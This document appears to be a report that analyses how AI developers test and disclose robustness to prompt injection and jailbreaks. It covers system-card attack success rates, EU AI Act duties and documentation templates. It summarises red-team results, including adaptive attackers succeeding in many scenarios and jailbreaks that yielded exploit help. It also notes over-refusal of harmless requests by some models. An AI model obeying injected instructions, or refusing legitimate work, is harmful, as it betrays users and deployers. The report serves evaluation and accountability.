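The old safeguards lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 by only 0.4 points, while the new ones lowered it by 6.6 points. A developer could truthfully describe the model as "protected by additional safeguards" in either case.

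The table also shows why it is hard to divide the credit when a developer changes the model and the safeguards together. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 with the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the new ones cuts the rate by 9.4 points, from 10.8% to 1.4%. If the model changes first, it accounts for 3.2 points and the safeguards for 6.2. If the safeguards change first, they account for 8.9 points and the model for 0.5. Readers can see this only if the developer publishes all four combinations. Given just the first and last figures, they may credit whichever change the announcement emphasises.

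A fair test with the safeguards on needs attacks developed against the complete product, because attacks developed against the model alone were not designed to get past a filter.

Small tests can make these comparisons misleading. Anthropic also tested agents that operate a computer, with an adaptive attacker that had up to 200 attempts. For Sonnet 4.5 in extended thinking mode, in which it reasons for longer before answering, the safeguards lowered the attack success rate for a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate at 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. All the rates at 200 attempts are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios. If so, the rise was from 12 scenarios to 13, which is no evidence that the safeguards did harm. Opus 4.5 in the same mode scored 0% at 200 attempts, even without safeguards. That is a clear improvement on Sonnet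 4.5, but with no successes in 14 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0% to 23%.

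## What laws, standards and documentation templates ask for

Unless a law or customer requires otherwise, developers choose which robustness tests to run and how much to publish. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some systems to be robust and their developers to document how they built and tested them. But it leaves the tests and pass marks to technical standards, and the European standard on robustness is still a draft. Templates such as model cards contain more specific questions, but answering them is voluntary.

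### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The Act's robustness duty falls on the *provider* of a high-risk AI system, normally the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as screening job applicants, grading exams or assessing people's credit, or if it forms part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Once the duty applies, a provider that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

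Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Paragraph 4 covers accidental failures and requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Paragraph 5 treats attacks as a cybersecurity matter and calls for measures, where appropriate, against threats including poisoned training data and adversarial examples. A provider's documents may therefore report the results of adversarial tests under "cybersecurity" rather than "robustness".

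Neither paragraph specifies a training method, a metric or a threshold, so a provider could respond to the risk of adversarial examples with adversarial training, an input filter or human review of unusual cases. Article 15 also doesn't mention distribution shift by name, although a new scanner would presumably count as an inconsistency in the system's surroundings. Article 10 requires training and test data to suit the setting in which the system will work. Paragraph 2 of Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which Tamponi and colleagues read as an admission that suitable ones don't yet exist.

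The provider must write two documents relevant to robustness. One is the technical documentation required by Article 11, which must be ready before the system goes on sale. Annex IV lists its contents, which include the methods and steps of development, the training techniques, and what the system "is designed to optimise for". For a classifier trained with group DRO, that should mean the highest loss among the training hospitals. The provider must also describe the test data and the metrics for robustness, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. National authorities can ask for this file for ten years, but the Act doesn't require the provider to publish it.

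The other document is the instructions for use, which go to the organisations that deploy the system. Article 13 requires them to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. A hospital could therefore learn that the classifier is less accurate on slides from an unfamiliar scanner, but not how the provider trained it.

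Annex IV covers both the training method and the test result, but it doesn't require evidence that the method caused the result. A provider could describe its adversarial training in detail and attach a valid test report without testing a version of the model trained without it.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 15 covers any high-risk system built on one of these models, but not the model itself.

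Article 53 requires the provider to document how it trained and tested the model, and the results of its evaluation. Annex XI adds the training techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them. On request, the provider must give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities. Open-source models are mostly exempt.

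Companies that build on a general-purpose model receive less information. The provider must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but the minimum list in Annex XII doesn't mention robustness or attack tests. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model may therefore have to document the tool's robustness without knowing how the developer tested the model.

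Providers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must carry out adversarial testing and document the tests, detailed evaluation results and changes to the model such as fine-tuning. The testing is meant to find and reduce systemic risks, so it may not have to cover whether a browser agent obeys instructions hidden in an email.

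The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust to adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks. They also send the AI Office a Model Report that describes the safeguards, their limitations and the evaluation results. The Code sets no maximum attack success rate, and Tamponi and colleagues conclude that it is as unclear as the Act about how to define and assess robustness.

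| Document | Recipient | Training method | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for a high-risk system | Authorities, and the assessment body if there is one | Yes | Yes, with signed reports |
| Instructions for use of a high-risk system | Organisations that deploy it | No | Yes, with conditions that affect them |
| Technical documentation for a general-purpose model | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes | Yes, in more detail if the model poses systemic risk |
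| Model Report under the Code of Practice | AI Office | As part of the account of safeguards | Yes |

### European and international standards

The Commission has asked European standards bodies to write *harmonised standards* for the Act. They are voluntary, but authorities presume that a provider who follows one meets the legal requirements it covers. This presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Providers' technical documentation must list the standards they applied or explain what they did instead.

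Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the request in May 2023 but missed its April 2025 deadline. When Tamponi and colleagues reviewed the programme in November 2025, it had 25 activities under way and 15 published standards, and the bodies expected to finish in early 2026. The draft closest to Article 15's robustness duty is prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, while prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity. A provider that claims robustness to both unfamiliar hospitals and adversarial examples will probably need both. The prefix "pr" marks a draft, and a provider that follows a draft gets no presumption of conformity.

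The international ISO/IEC 24029 standards cover only neural networks. Part 1, which CEN and CENELEC have adopted, is an overview of ways to assess robustness. It describes statistical methods, which measure how far performance falls from an undisturbed baseline; formal methods, which provide mathematical proofs under restrictive assumptions; and empirical methods, which rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. According to Tamponi and colleagues, Part 1 defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no real system could do. Researchers often use other definitions, partly because the text is copyrighted and behind a paywall.

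Part 2 describes formal methods in more detail, but it wasn't a European standard in November 2025. Part 3 was still in preparation, and Tamponi and colleagues expected it to cover tests and metrics for adversarial robustness and distribution shift. That would make it the part closest to the evaluations developers already run. The series is about assessing networks, so it offers guidance on test results but not on choosing a training method.

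### Whether one standard can serve every system

Tamponi and colleagues object mainly that general standards let the provider choose the test. The maker of a tuberculosis classifier could attack it with altered X-rays or test it on patients from another country, and either choice might satisfy a requirement to "assess robustness with suitable metrics". Providers have to work out for themselves which test matters, and an unscrupulous one can run several and report only the test that its product passes.

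The Commission's documents are inconsistent about how specific the standards should be. In a report, its Joint Research Centre asks for a small number of general requirements, with rules for particular sectors only when strictly necessary. It also wants the general requirements to be prescriptive enough for specific uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. In its formal request to the standards bodies, the Commission is more concrete and calls for verifiable technical specifications with testing procedures. Where a standard can't cover every use, it should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to choose among them. Tamponi and colleagues find that neither the existing nor the planned robustness standards appear to meet this request, but they based that judgement partly on a work programme, and the finished standards may contain more.

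One proposal is to add layers beneath the general standards, which would define terms, principles and the minimum evidence. Standards for each domain would list the disturbances that matter there and link them to stages of development. For a system that reads CT scans, the list might include the scanner model, the patient's size and the radiation dose. The standards bodies would also keep an online repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, including their limitations. Providers could add new methods and their own experience to it. Regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise tests under realistic conditions, would complement the benchmarks.

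One general standard is easier to write and maintain than dozens of detailed ones, and it gives companies in different sectors the same vocabulary. Detailed standards can go out of date. If a 2018 standard had prescribed that year's usual attacks, several defences that researchers broke soon afterwards would have passed it. Fixing a test's details in advance also lets developers prepare for it.

The repository is meant to deal with this problem, since the standards bodies could update it faster than a standard. But new contributions from providers would have only informative status until an official update. A company that wants legal certainty would therefore have good reason to keep the older test, even after a better one appears in the repository. Tamponi and colleagues don't draft a standard for any domain, so it's hard to tell whether the layers would reduce a provider's freedom to choose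 an easy test or only give it more tests to choose from.

In their study of auditing, Owotogbe and colleagues suggest a compromise that would standardise what a developer must do to support a claim but leave the choice of test open. Every report would have to define the claim, meet a minimum standard of evidence, disclose what the auditor could inspect and justify its choice of method. A provider could still choose an easy test, but readers would be able to see that choice.

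### Shared vocabulary and model cards

The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary vocabulary for attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), which it updated in March 2025. The document classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which they happen. For example, an *evasion* attack changes an input to a finished model, while a *poisoning* attack tampers with the model or its training data. A developer who writes "we tested resistance to evasion attacks, in NIST's sense" makes clear that the test didn't cover poisoning. The document treats generative models separately and includes indirect prompt injection. It also describes defences, including adversarial training and randomised smoothing, and their limitations, but it has no reporting form and sets no level of robustness that a system should reach.

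Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as short documents that accompany a trained model. The template has fields for the training algorithm, intended use, evaluation data and metrics, and for results broken down by relevant factors such as groups of people, camera types or lighting conditions. This breakdown makes it well suited to reporting accuracy on the worst group or under a change of equipment. It is less suited to reporting robustness to attacks, because it has no field for what the attacker knew or how many attempts they had.

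### Audit Cards

Some of the missing information concerns the test itself and the people who ran it. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a template for this context, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It has six headings:

- who the evaluators were, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, and whether it was the model alone or a larger system;
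- how they did it and how to interpret the scores;
- what access, time, computing power and money they had;
- who chose and paid them;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors.

Under each heading, the evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They should also say what would make the result obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or a new use for the system.

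Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 against the template, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the selection and payment of evaluators. None gave criteria for obsolescence. The scores measure disclosure, not test quality, so a report can get full marks for the review item if it discloses that there was no review and justifies this.

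Official guidance often has the same gaps. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 governance documents, including laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies, and found only two that asked for or included disclosure of the evaluators' access and resources. They credited the EU with every item in the template, but they scored the AI Act together with the third draft of the Code of Practice. Their yes-or-no scale also didn't measure how much detail a document required.

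An Audit Card describes the evaluation but not how the developer trained the model, so it would have to accompany a model card or similar document. It can't guarantee that its information is true, and filling it in takes time that small teams might otherwise spend on testing. But even a short answer about access would let readers know whether attackers could see a model's gradients or only its outputs, which can determine how much a low attack success rate means.

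### A template for one domain

*RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) offers something close to the domain layer that Tamponi and colleagues want. Its free software tests programs that detect epileptic seizures in EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It applies 14 kinds of disturbance, including lost electrodes, poor contact with the scalp, interference from power lines and two adversarial attacks, one of them PGD. Most have several levels of severity, so the developer gets a curve of performance against severity instead of a single pass or fail.

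The software comes with a model card and a checklist. The developer reports how many seizures the detector found, how many false alarms it raised per day, and how early or late it raised the correct ones. Every experiment must also appear in a results file that the software generates and nobody edits by hand. The template mainly covers tests. The checklist includes training code if the developer trained or fine-tuned the detector, but the software doesn't assess the training.

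Mohammadi and Zarei tried it on one recent detector, using recordings from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia. These are the results with added random noise:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Seizures found | Alarms that were correct | False alarms per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dB (almost no noise) | 57% | 69% | 16.7 |
| 20 dB | 56% | 71% | 14.7 |
| 5 dB | 44% | 82% | 6.2 |
| 0 dB (noise as strong as the signal) | 36% | 94% | 1.5 |

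Under heavy noise, the detector raised fewer alarms overall, so false alarms fell, but it missed nearly two thirds of seizures. A report that gave only false alarms would make this look like an improvement. A template that requires developers to report both false alarms and missed seizures prevents that mistake.

The card's summary can still hide a bad result. For each family of disturbances, it averages the lowest scores from the separate experiments and does the same for the highest scores. In the demonstration, the lowest F1 score (which combines the share of seizures found with the share of alarms that were correct) was 0.52 for random noise, 0.60 for sudden spikes, and 0.62 for both power-line interference and filtering errors. The card would report about 0.59 as the low end for the whole family, and only readers who opened the results file would find the 0.52.

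A more serious weakness is that every disturbance is simulated. Mohammadi and Zarei argue that a test on a second collection of recordings is unnecessary because their simulations cover the differences between hospitals more thoroughly than such a test would. But Taori and colleagues found that, for photographs, robustness to synthetic changes poorly predicted robustness to natural ones. EEG may be different, but testing one detector on one collection can't establish that. The software supports four public collections, so a developer could easily test on a second one. The size of the adversarial changes is also hard to interpret, because the software applies them to rescaled data instead of data in microvolts, the unit clinicians use to read an EEG.

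### What auditors should ask about training

None of these templates covers whether the training method made the difference, but the auditing study by Owotogbe and colleagues does. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and used them to draw up 43 requirements for a robustness audit. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement and, in response to comments, added a 44th on models, data and services from outside suppliers. Under this requirement, the company with the recruitment tool would have to state how its limited access to the language model restricts what it can conclude.

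One requirement is that the audit should assess whether training methods such as adversarial training or robust optimisation address the identified risks and improve robustness under the conditions tested. Owotogbe and colleagues add that auditors should verify any improvement by testing rather than assume it because the developer used the method. Another requirement is that the auditor should check for trade-offs by comparing properties such as accuracy, fairness and computing requirements before and after the change. Together these come close to requiring an ablation, although neither specifies that everything else must stay fixed between the two versions.

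The requirement on training methods received 73% agreement from practitioners, the second lowest of the 43 requirements, with 21% neutral. The wording may partly explain this. In the table of survey results, audits "should apply" training-time methods, whereas in the final text they should assess whether such methods work. If respondents read the first version, some may have objected to auditors doing the developer's job. One complained of "a conflation of auditing with engineering". Others wanted audits to examine the methods' actual effect and drawbacks, as the final text asks.

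The survey is weak evidence for any single requirement. Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people through GitHub and LinkedIn, and 143 (8.3%) replied. Of the 128 whose answers they kept, about four in five had three years' experience or less in assessing or auditing robustness, and only 42 said they had taken part in such an audit or assessment. Every rated requirement received at least 72% agreement, so the ratings do little to show which ones are essential. The new requirement on outside suppliers has no rating because it was added as a result of the survey.

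The literature search required papers to mention both practitioners (or similar people) and interviews or surveys, so it could have missed technical work on how to test training methods. Most importantly, the ratings record opinions about whether the requirements are relevant and practical. Nobody has yet used the full set in a real audit, so there is no evidence that auditors who follow it catch more false robustness claims than those who don't.

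## What AI developers now publish about robustness

The largest AI developers publish most of their robustness results in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. The companies write the cards themselves and, with no binding template, decide which results to include. A card with more figures lets readers check a claim more thoroughly, but publishing figures doesn't make a model harder to attack.

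New cards appear every few weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5.5 and another for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively, so a statement that "the model" resists misuse could be true of only one of them. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful differences between the new card's training summary and those in earlier cards.

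### What the documents cover

The table compares Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the 2025 paper on Gemini 2.5 by Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method named | None for prompt injection | None for prompt injection | Adversarial training with GPT-Red, an automated attacker | Adversarial fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
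| Method described | No | No | In outline | Step by step |
| Uses tested | Coding, computer use, browsing, other tools | Coding, computer use, browsing, other tools | Chat, coding, computer use, other tools | Email, calendar and five other tools |
| Attacks | Fixed and adaptive | Fixed and adaptive, some transferred from earlier models | Fixed and adaptive | Fixed and adaptive |
| Attempts | 1 to 200 | 1 to 200 | 1 to 15 in the outside prompt injection test | Automated search (2,160 queries for the most successful method) |
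| Safeguards | On and off | On and off | On in some tests, off in others | With and without a warning in the prompt |

Anthropic publishes the most results for prompt injection but the least about training. Its sections on prompt injection cover only tests and safeguards, so readers can see that one model resists attacks better than another but not how Anthropic achieved this. Google's paper explains the training in detail but covers a much older model.

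The documents also differ in how they report uncertainty. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests. Anthropic gives no intervals for prompt injection, but for Opus 5 it does give counts, such as 13 of 40 scenarios, that readers can use to calculate them. Its card for Opus 4.6 gives only percentages for coding and computer use.

### Claude Opus 4.6: from 0% to 78.6%

Anthropic reports these results for Opus 4.6 in extended thinking mode. Each result is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds in a scenario. The coding, browser and computer-use results are for the model without extra safeguards.

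| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Browser | 10 | 2.06% |
| Other tools (fixed attacks) | 100 | 21.7% |
| Computer use, older attacker | 200 | 0% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | 200 | 78.6% |

Someone could quote this card to show either that Opus 4.6 is immune to prompt injection or that attacks succeed against it in nearly four scenarios out of five. The product explains some of the difference, but the two computer-use rows have the same model, the same kind of product and the same number of attempts, and differ only in the attacker. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already reached 0% against the older version of Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger one.

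The 0% for coding may therefore also reflect a weak attacker. Five months later, Anthropic reported that Shade had succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios against the newer Opus 4.8. Either Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.6 or the attacker had improved. Opus 4.6's result in the later test would help to show which, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. The computer-use percentages again fit a total of 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic gives for the same test of Opus 5. If the total is 14, 78.6% is 11 scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 95%, and the drop to 57.1% with safeguards is a difference of three scenarios. The coding percentages fit a total of 40 scenarios, and zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

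Extended thinking had made earlier Claude models more resistant, but in this benchmark's result for other tools, it raised Opus 4.6's attack success rate from 14.8% to 21.7%. Anthropic couldn't find out why, because Gray Swan doesn't share the scenarios or the model's responses. Withholding them prevents developers from training on the test, but also from diagnosing failures.

Published figures for the same model can change. The launch chart for Opus 4.5 showed a 63.0% attack success rate at 100 attempts, but the Opus 4.6 card lists 16.5% for Opus 4.5. In the meantime, Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic had stopped reporting direct prompt injections, which probably explains most of the drop.

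For the browser, Anthropic compared its old safeguards with new ones, this time without extended thinking. Of the 389 scenarios, attacks succeeded in one (0.26%) with the old safeguards and three (0.77%) with the new. The new safeguards raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in production. The trade-off could well be worthwhile, but Anthropic doesn't give the false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell whether it fell from, say, 15% to 1%, which would matter a great deal to users, or from 0.15% to 0.01%, which they would hardly notice.

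### Claude Opus 4.8: a browser agent with and without safeguards

By July, Anthropic had replaced the browser test with 129 environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers, people who attack systems in order to find weaknesses. It chose environments in which the agent would always see the attack. Each attack had ten attempts, and a program checked whether it had worked. These are the results with extended thinking:

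| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the older browser test, 0.29% of attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded. The figure for Opus 4.8 is about a hundred times higher, but it comes from a new, harder test, so we can't tell from the two figures which model is more resistant.

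The effect of the safeguards on Opus 4.8 is much clearer, because the results with and without them come from the same model and the same attacks. Auto mode combines two safeguards. Probes flag text the agent reads that looks like an injected instruction, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions. Together they cut the number of successful attempts from about 406 out of 1,290 to one.

Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, which always uses the probes. Customers who don't turn on auto mode have the probes without the classifier, and neither column covers that configuration. Anthropic left it out so that it could compare the bare model with its safest setting. Results from the other tests suggest that the probes alone are much less effective than the probes and classifier together. For Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, the probes reduced the number of vulnerable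 coding scenarios from 23 to 15 out of 40. In computer use, the number of vulnerable scenarios rose from seven to eight out of 14, although the share of successful attempts fell from 7.14% to 5.11%.

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. It doesn't report browser results for each layer alone, which would test that argument. It also doesn't say whether the red-teamers could practise against auto mode, and it gives no figure for how often the classifier blocks legitimate actions.

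The models' ranking also depends on the product. Mythos 5 was one of the most resistant models in the coding test, where 0.45% of attempts succeeded, but it did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 in the browser without safeguards. A customer who needs a browser agent would learn little from the coding result.

### GPT-6 Astra: "new robustness safety training techniques"

OpenAI made its claims about GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at release, in three documents. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) credited "new training techniques for model robustness" and reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 September, *Safety overview* (2026) attributed a significant improvement to "new robustness safety training techniques". The system card came out the same day.

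The card describes part of the training method. OpenAI trained Astra against prompt injections written by GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming agent, and rewarded resistance while trying to preserve the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks. It had used this approach before and expanded it for Astra. For cybersecurity, OpenAI has added simulated agent tasks since GPT-5.5, so that the model learns to act safely as well as answer safely. For biology, it worked on the kinds of request that earlier models had refused too rarely or too often. It also trained the model separately from the classifiers around it, so that both would be less likely to fail on the same attack.

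OpenAI doesn't say in these passages how many attacks it used, when in training it used them, or which of the techniques were new. Its before-and-after comparison uses two different models, and Astra also had changes to its pre-training data and alignment training and is more capable in general. OpenAI says it believes the high refusal rates reflect its robustness training. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require a version of Astra without that training.

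The card also contains a qualification that is missing from *Path to Astra*. OpenAI used attackers such as GPT-Red to generate the test prompts and instructed them to defeat earlier GPT models. Low scores for those models are therefore partly a product of how OpenAI built the test. The table gives the share of attacks that each model refused, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in production. (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol are different models.)

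| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Chance can't explain the gain in the cyber row, where the 95% intervals are 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra. But the intervals cover only sampling error, not the bias from choosing prompts that beat the older model. Such a bias can be large. In Google's tests of Gemini 2.5, the best new attacks succeeded far more often than those developed against an older model.

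OpenAI took two steps to deal with this problem. First, it took half the prompts in each category from an attacker it hadn't used to generate training data. The table gives one figure for both halves, though, and separate figures would be better evidence of general robustness. Second, OpenAI ran attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation and differ considerably from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models against these too. This result matters more than the 91.5% for a claim about new attacks, but OpenAI presents it only as a graph and left it out of the September 1 announcement.

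The last two columns of the table show that the name of a training method is not enough to predict a model's robustness. OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had the same types of data and training as Astra, but they refused 11 to 25 percentage points fewer of the biology attacks. OpenAI also says some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

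GPT-5.5 shows how quickly a good score on known attacks goes out of date. OpenAI has retired two prompt injection tests from past system cards because recent models' scores were too close to perfect to tell the models apart. Among newer attacks, 43% of the cyber jailbreaks and nearly 90% of the biology ones succeeded against GPT-5.5. These figures are not evidence that GPT-5.5 had become weaker since its release.

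Anthropic's announcements simplify too. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The accompanying card reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. The model also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested, while helping with the largest share of harmless and dual-use ones.

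### Comparing Claude Opus 5 with its rivals

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic compares its models with those of other companies on a fixed set of indirect prompt injections from Gray Swan. A table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
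| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The attacks come from a contest in which people tried to hijack leading models in 28 scenarios. After removing duplicates, Anthropic selected 1,130 attacks that had worked on several of the target models. This selection favours attacks on weaknesses that many models share and could miss a weakness peculiar to Opus 5. The test can also be unfair to models targeted in the contest, since people wrote some of the attacks against them. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable for this reason, but it doesn't list the other targets.

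Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and reached the others through the public endpoints that paying developers use. Those endpoints may include safeguards that outsiders can't see or switch off. If so, the comparison favored the rivals, so safeguards can't explain Opus 5's lead. The rivals' figures are still ambiguous, because Muse Spark's 16.5% might describe the model alone or the model behind a filter.

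The gap is large, but it is based on only 28 scenarios. With equal weighting, Opus 5 would average 2.0% if attacks succeeded 56% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27. Muse Spark's 16.5% is equivalent to attacks always succeeding in between four and five scenarios and never in the rest. Anthropic gives no confidence intervals for either figure.

This is fairly good evidence that Opus 5 resists widely shared attacks better than the rivals in the table, but poor evidence of how well it resists an attacker who concentrates on one product. In the coding test, Shade had 200 attempts per scenario and succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended thinking. That result may understate the risk, because Gray Swan had optimised this version of Shade against earlier models before using it on Opus 5.

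OpenAI also published results from Gray Swan's contest attacks. The success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's, which is about a quarter as high, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different sets of attacks. OpenAI's set contains 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round, and the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was higher with it than with Anthropic's set (27.0% against 20.0%). OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled but doesn't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol had the same protection. If it didn't, the safeguards may account for part of Astra's improvement.

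### Developers' figures and outside tests

Readers can compare some of OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra with results from outside organisations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether the safeguarded product refused harmful biology requests and allowed harmless ones.

| Measure | OpenAI's own test | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Successful indirect prompt injections | 3.77% → 0.21% per query | 27.0% → 8.5% within 15 attempts (Gray Swan) |
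| Harmful biology requests handled safely | 94.3% → 99.8% (severe requests) | 66.2% → 82.9% refused (SecureBio) |
| Harmless biology requests allowed | 98.9% → 97.8% | 99% → 95.3% (SecureBio) |

The outside tests also found Astra harder to misuse than its predecessor, but they suggest it is less safe than OpenAI's own results do. The prompt injection figures differ partly because Gray Swan allowed more attempts. Another reason may be that OpenAI's internal test uses GPT-Red, which OpenAI also used to help train the model, while Gray Swan's attacks came from other people.

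SecureBio found that Astra failed to refuse about one in six harmful requests, even though SecureBio tested the product with safeguards and OpenAI's figure is for the model alone. The two organisations used different requests, and OpenAI's policy may permit some of those that SecureBio wanted the product to refuse. SecureBio also points out that the answers a model gives instead of refusing vary a lot in risk. On harmless requests, OpenAI describes a slight regression, with refusals rising from about 1% to about 2%. In SecureBio's test, they rose from 1% to nearly 5%.

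OpenAI also hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's severity criteria. These testers could see which layer of safeguards had blocked an attack. OpenAI's own red-teamers had more access, including to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and they found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing software exploits. OpenAI says it has since added mitigations. The external testers' result is therefore better evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find with limited access than that none exist.

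The developer published all these outside results in its own card, so they are still partly self-reported. By contrast, a government body published the results of the contest that CAISI described. Anthropic names METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators for Opus 5.5, but it doesn't link their work to its claim about prompt injection.

### What the companies leave out, and why

OpenAI says the safeguards part of its card is a public summary of an internal report, and that the summary leaves out details that might help attackers. It withholds its detailed biological attack scenarios for the same reason, but has shared them with selected outside experts.

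Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to check a draft of the alignment section of the Opus 5 card against internal discussions, and it published the instructions. In them, Anthropic explains that it leaves some things out because it doesn't want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims that it can't yet support. Anthropic also stopped reporting Gray Swan's older benchmark because Claude models had been close to the maximum score for several releases. Previous cards included results from a public bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the latest model directly, but the bounty for Opus 5 wasn't ready when the card came out.

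The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold working attacks and the details of a filter, but a weaker reason to withhold an ablation. If OpenAI published the refusal rates of two versions of Astra, trained with and without GPT-Red's attacks, an attacker would learn almost nothing from the figures about how to break either version. Competition and cost are more plausible obstacles, since training a second version of a frontier model is expensive. But a developer could run the comparison on a smaller model or on the final stage of training alone. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its robustness results why it hasn't published such a comparison.

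## Writing a robustness disclosure and checking one

Readers can check a robustness claim if the developer reports nine things, from the wording of the claim to the date of the test. The developer knows most of them by the time a product ships. The main exception is the score of a fair baseline, which usually requires extra training runs.

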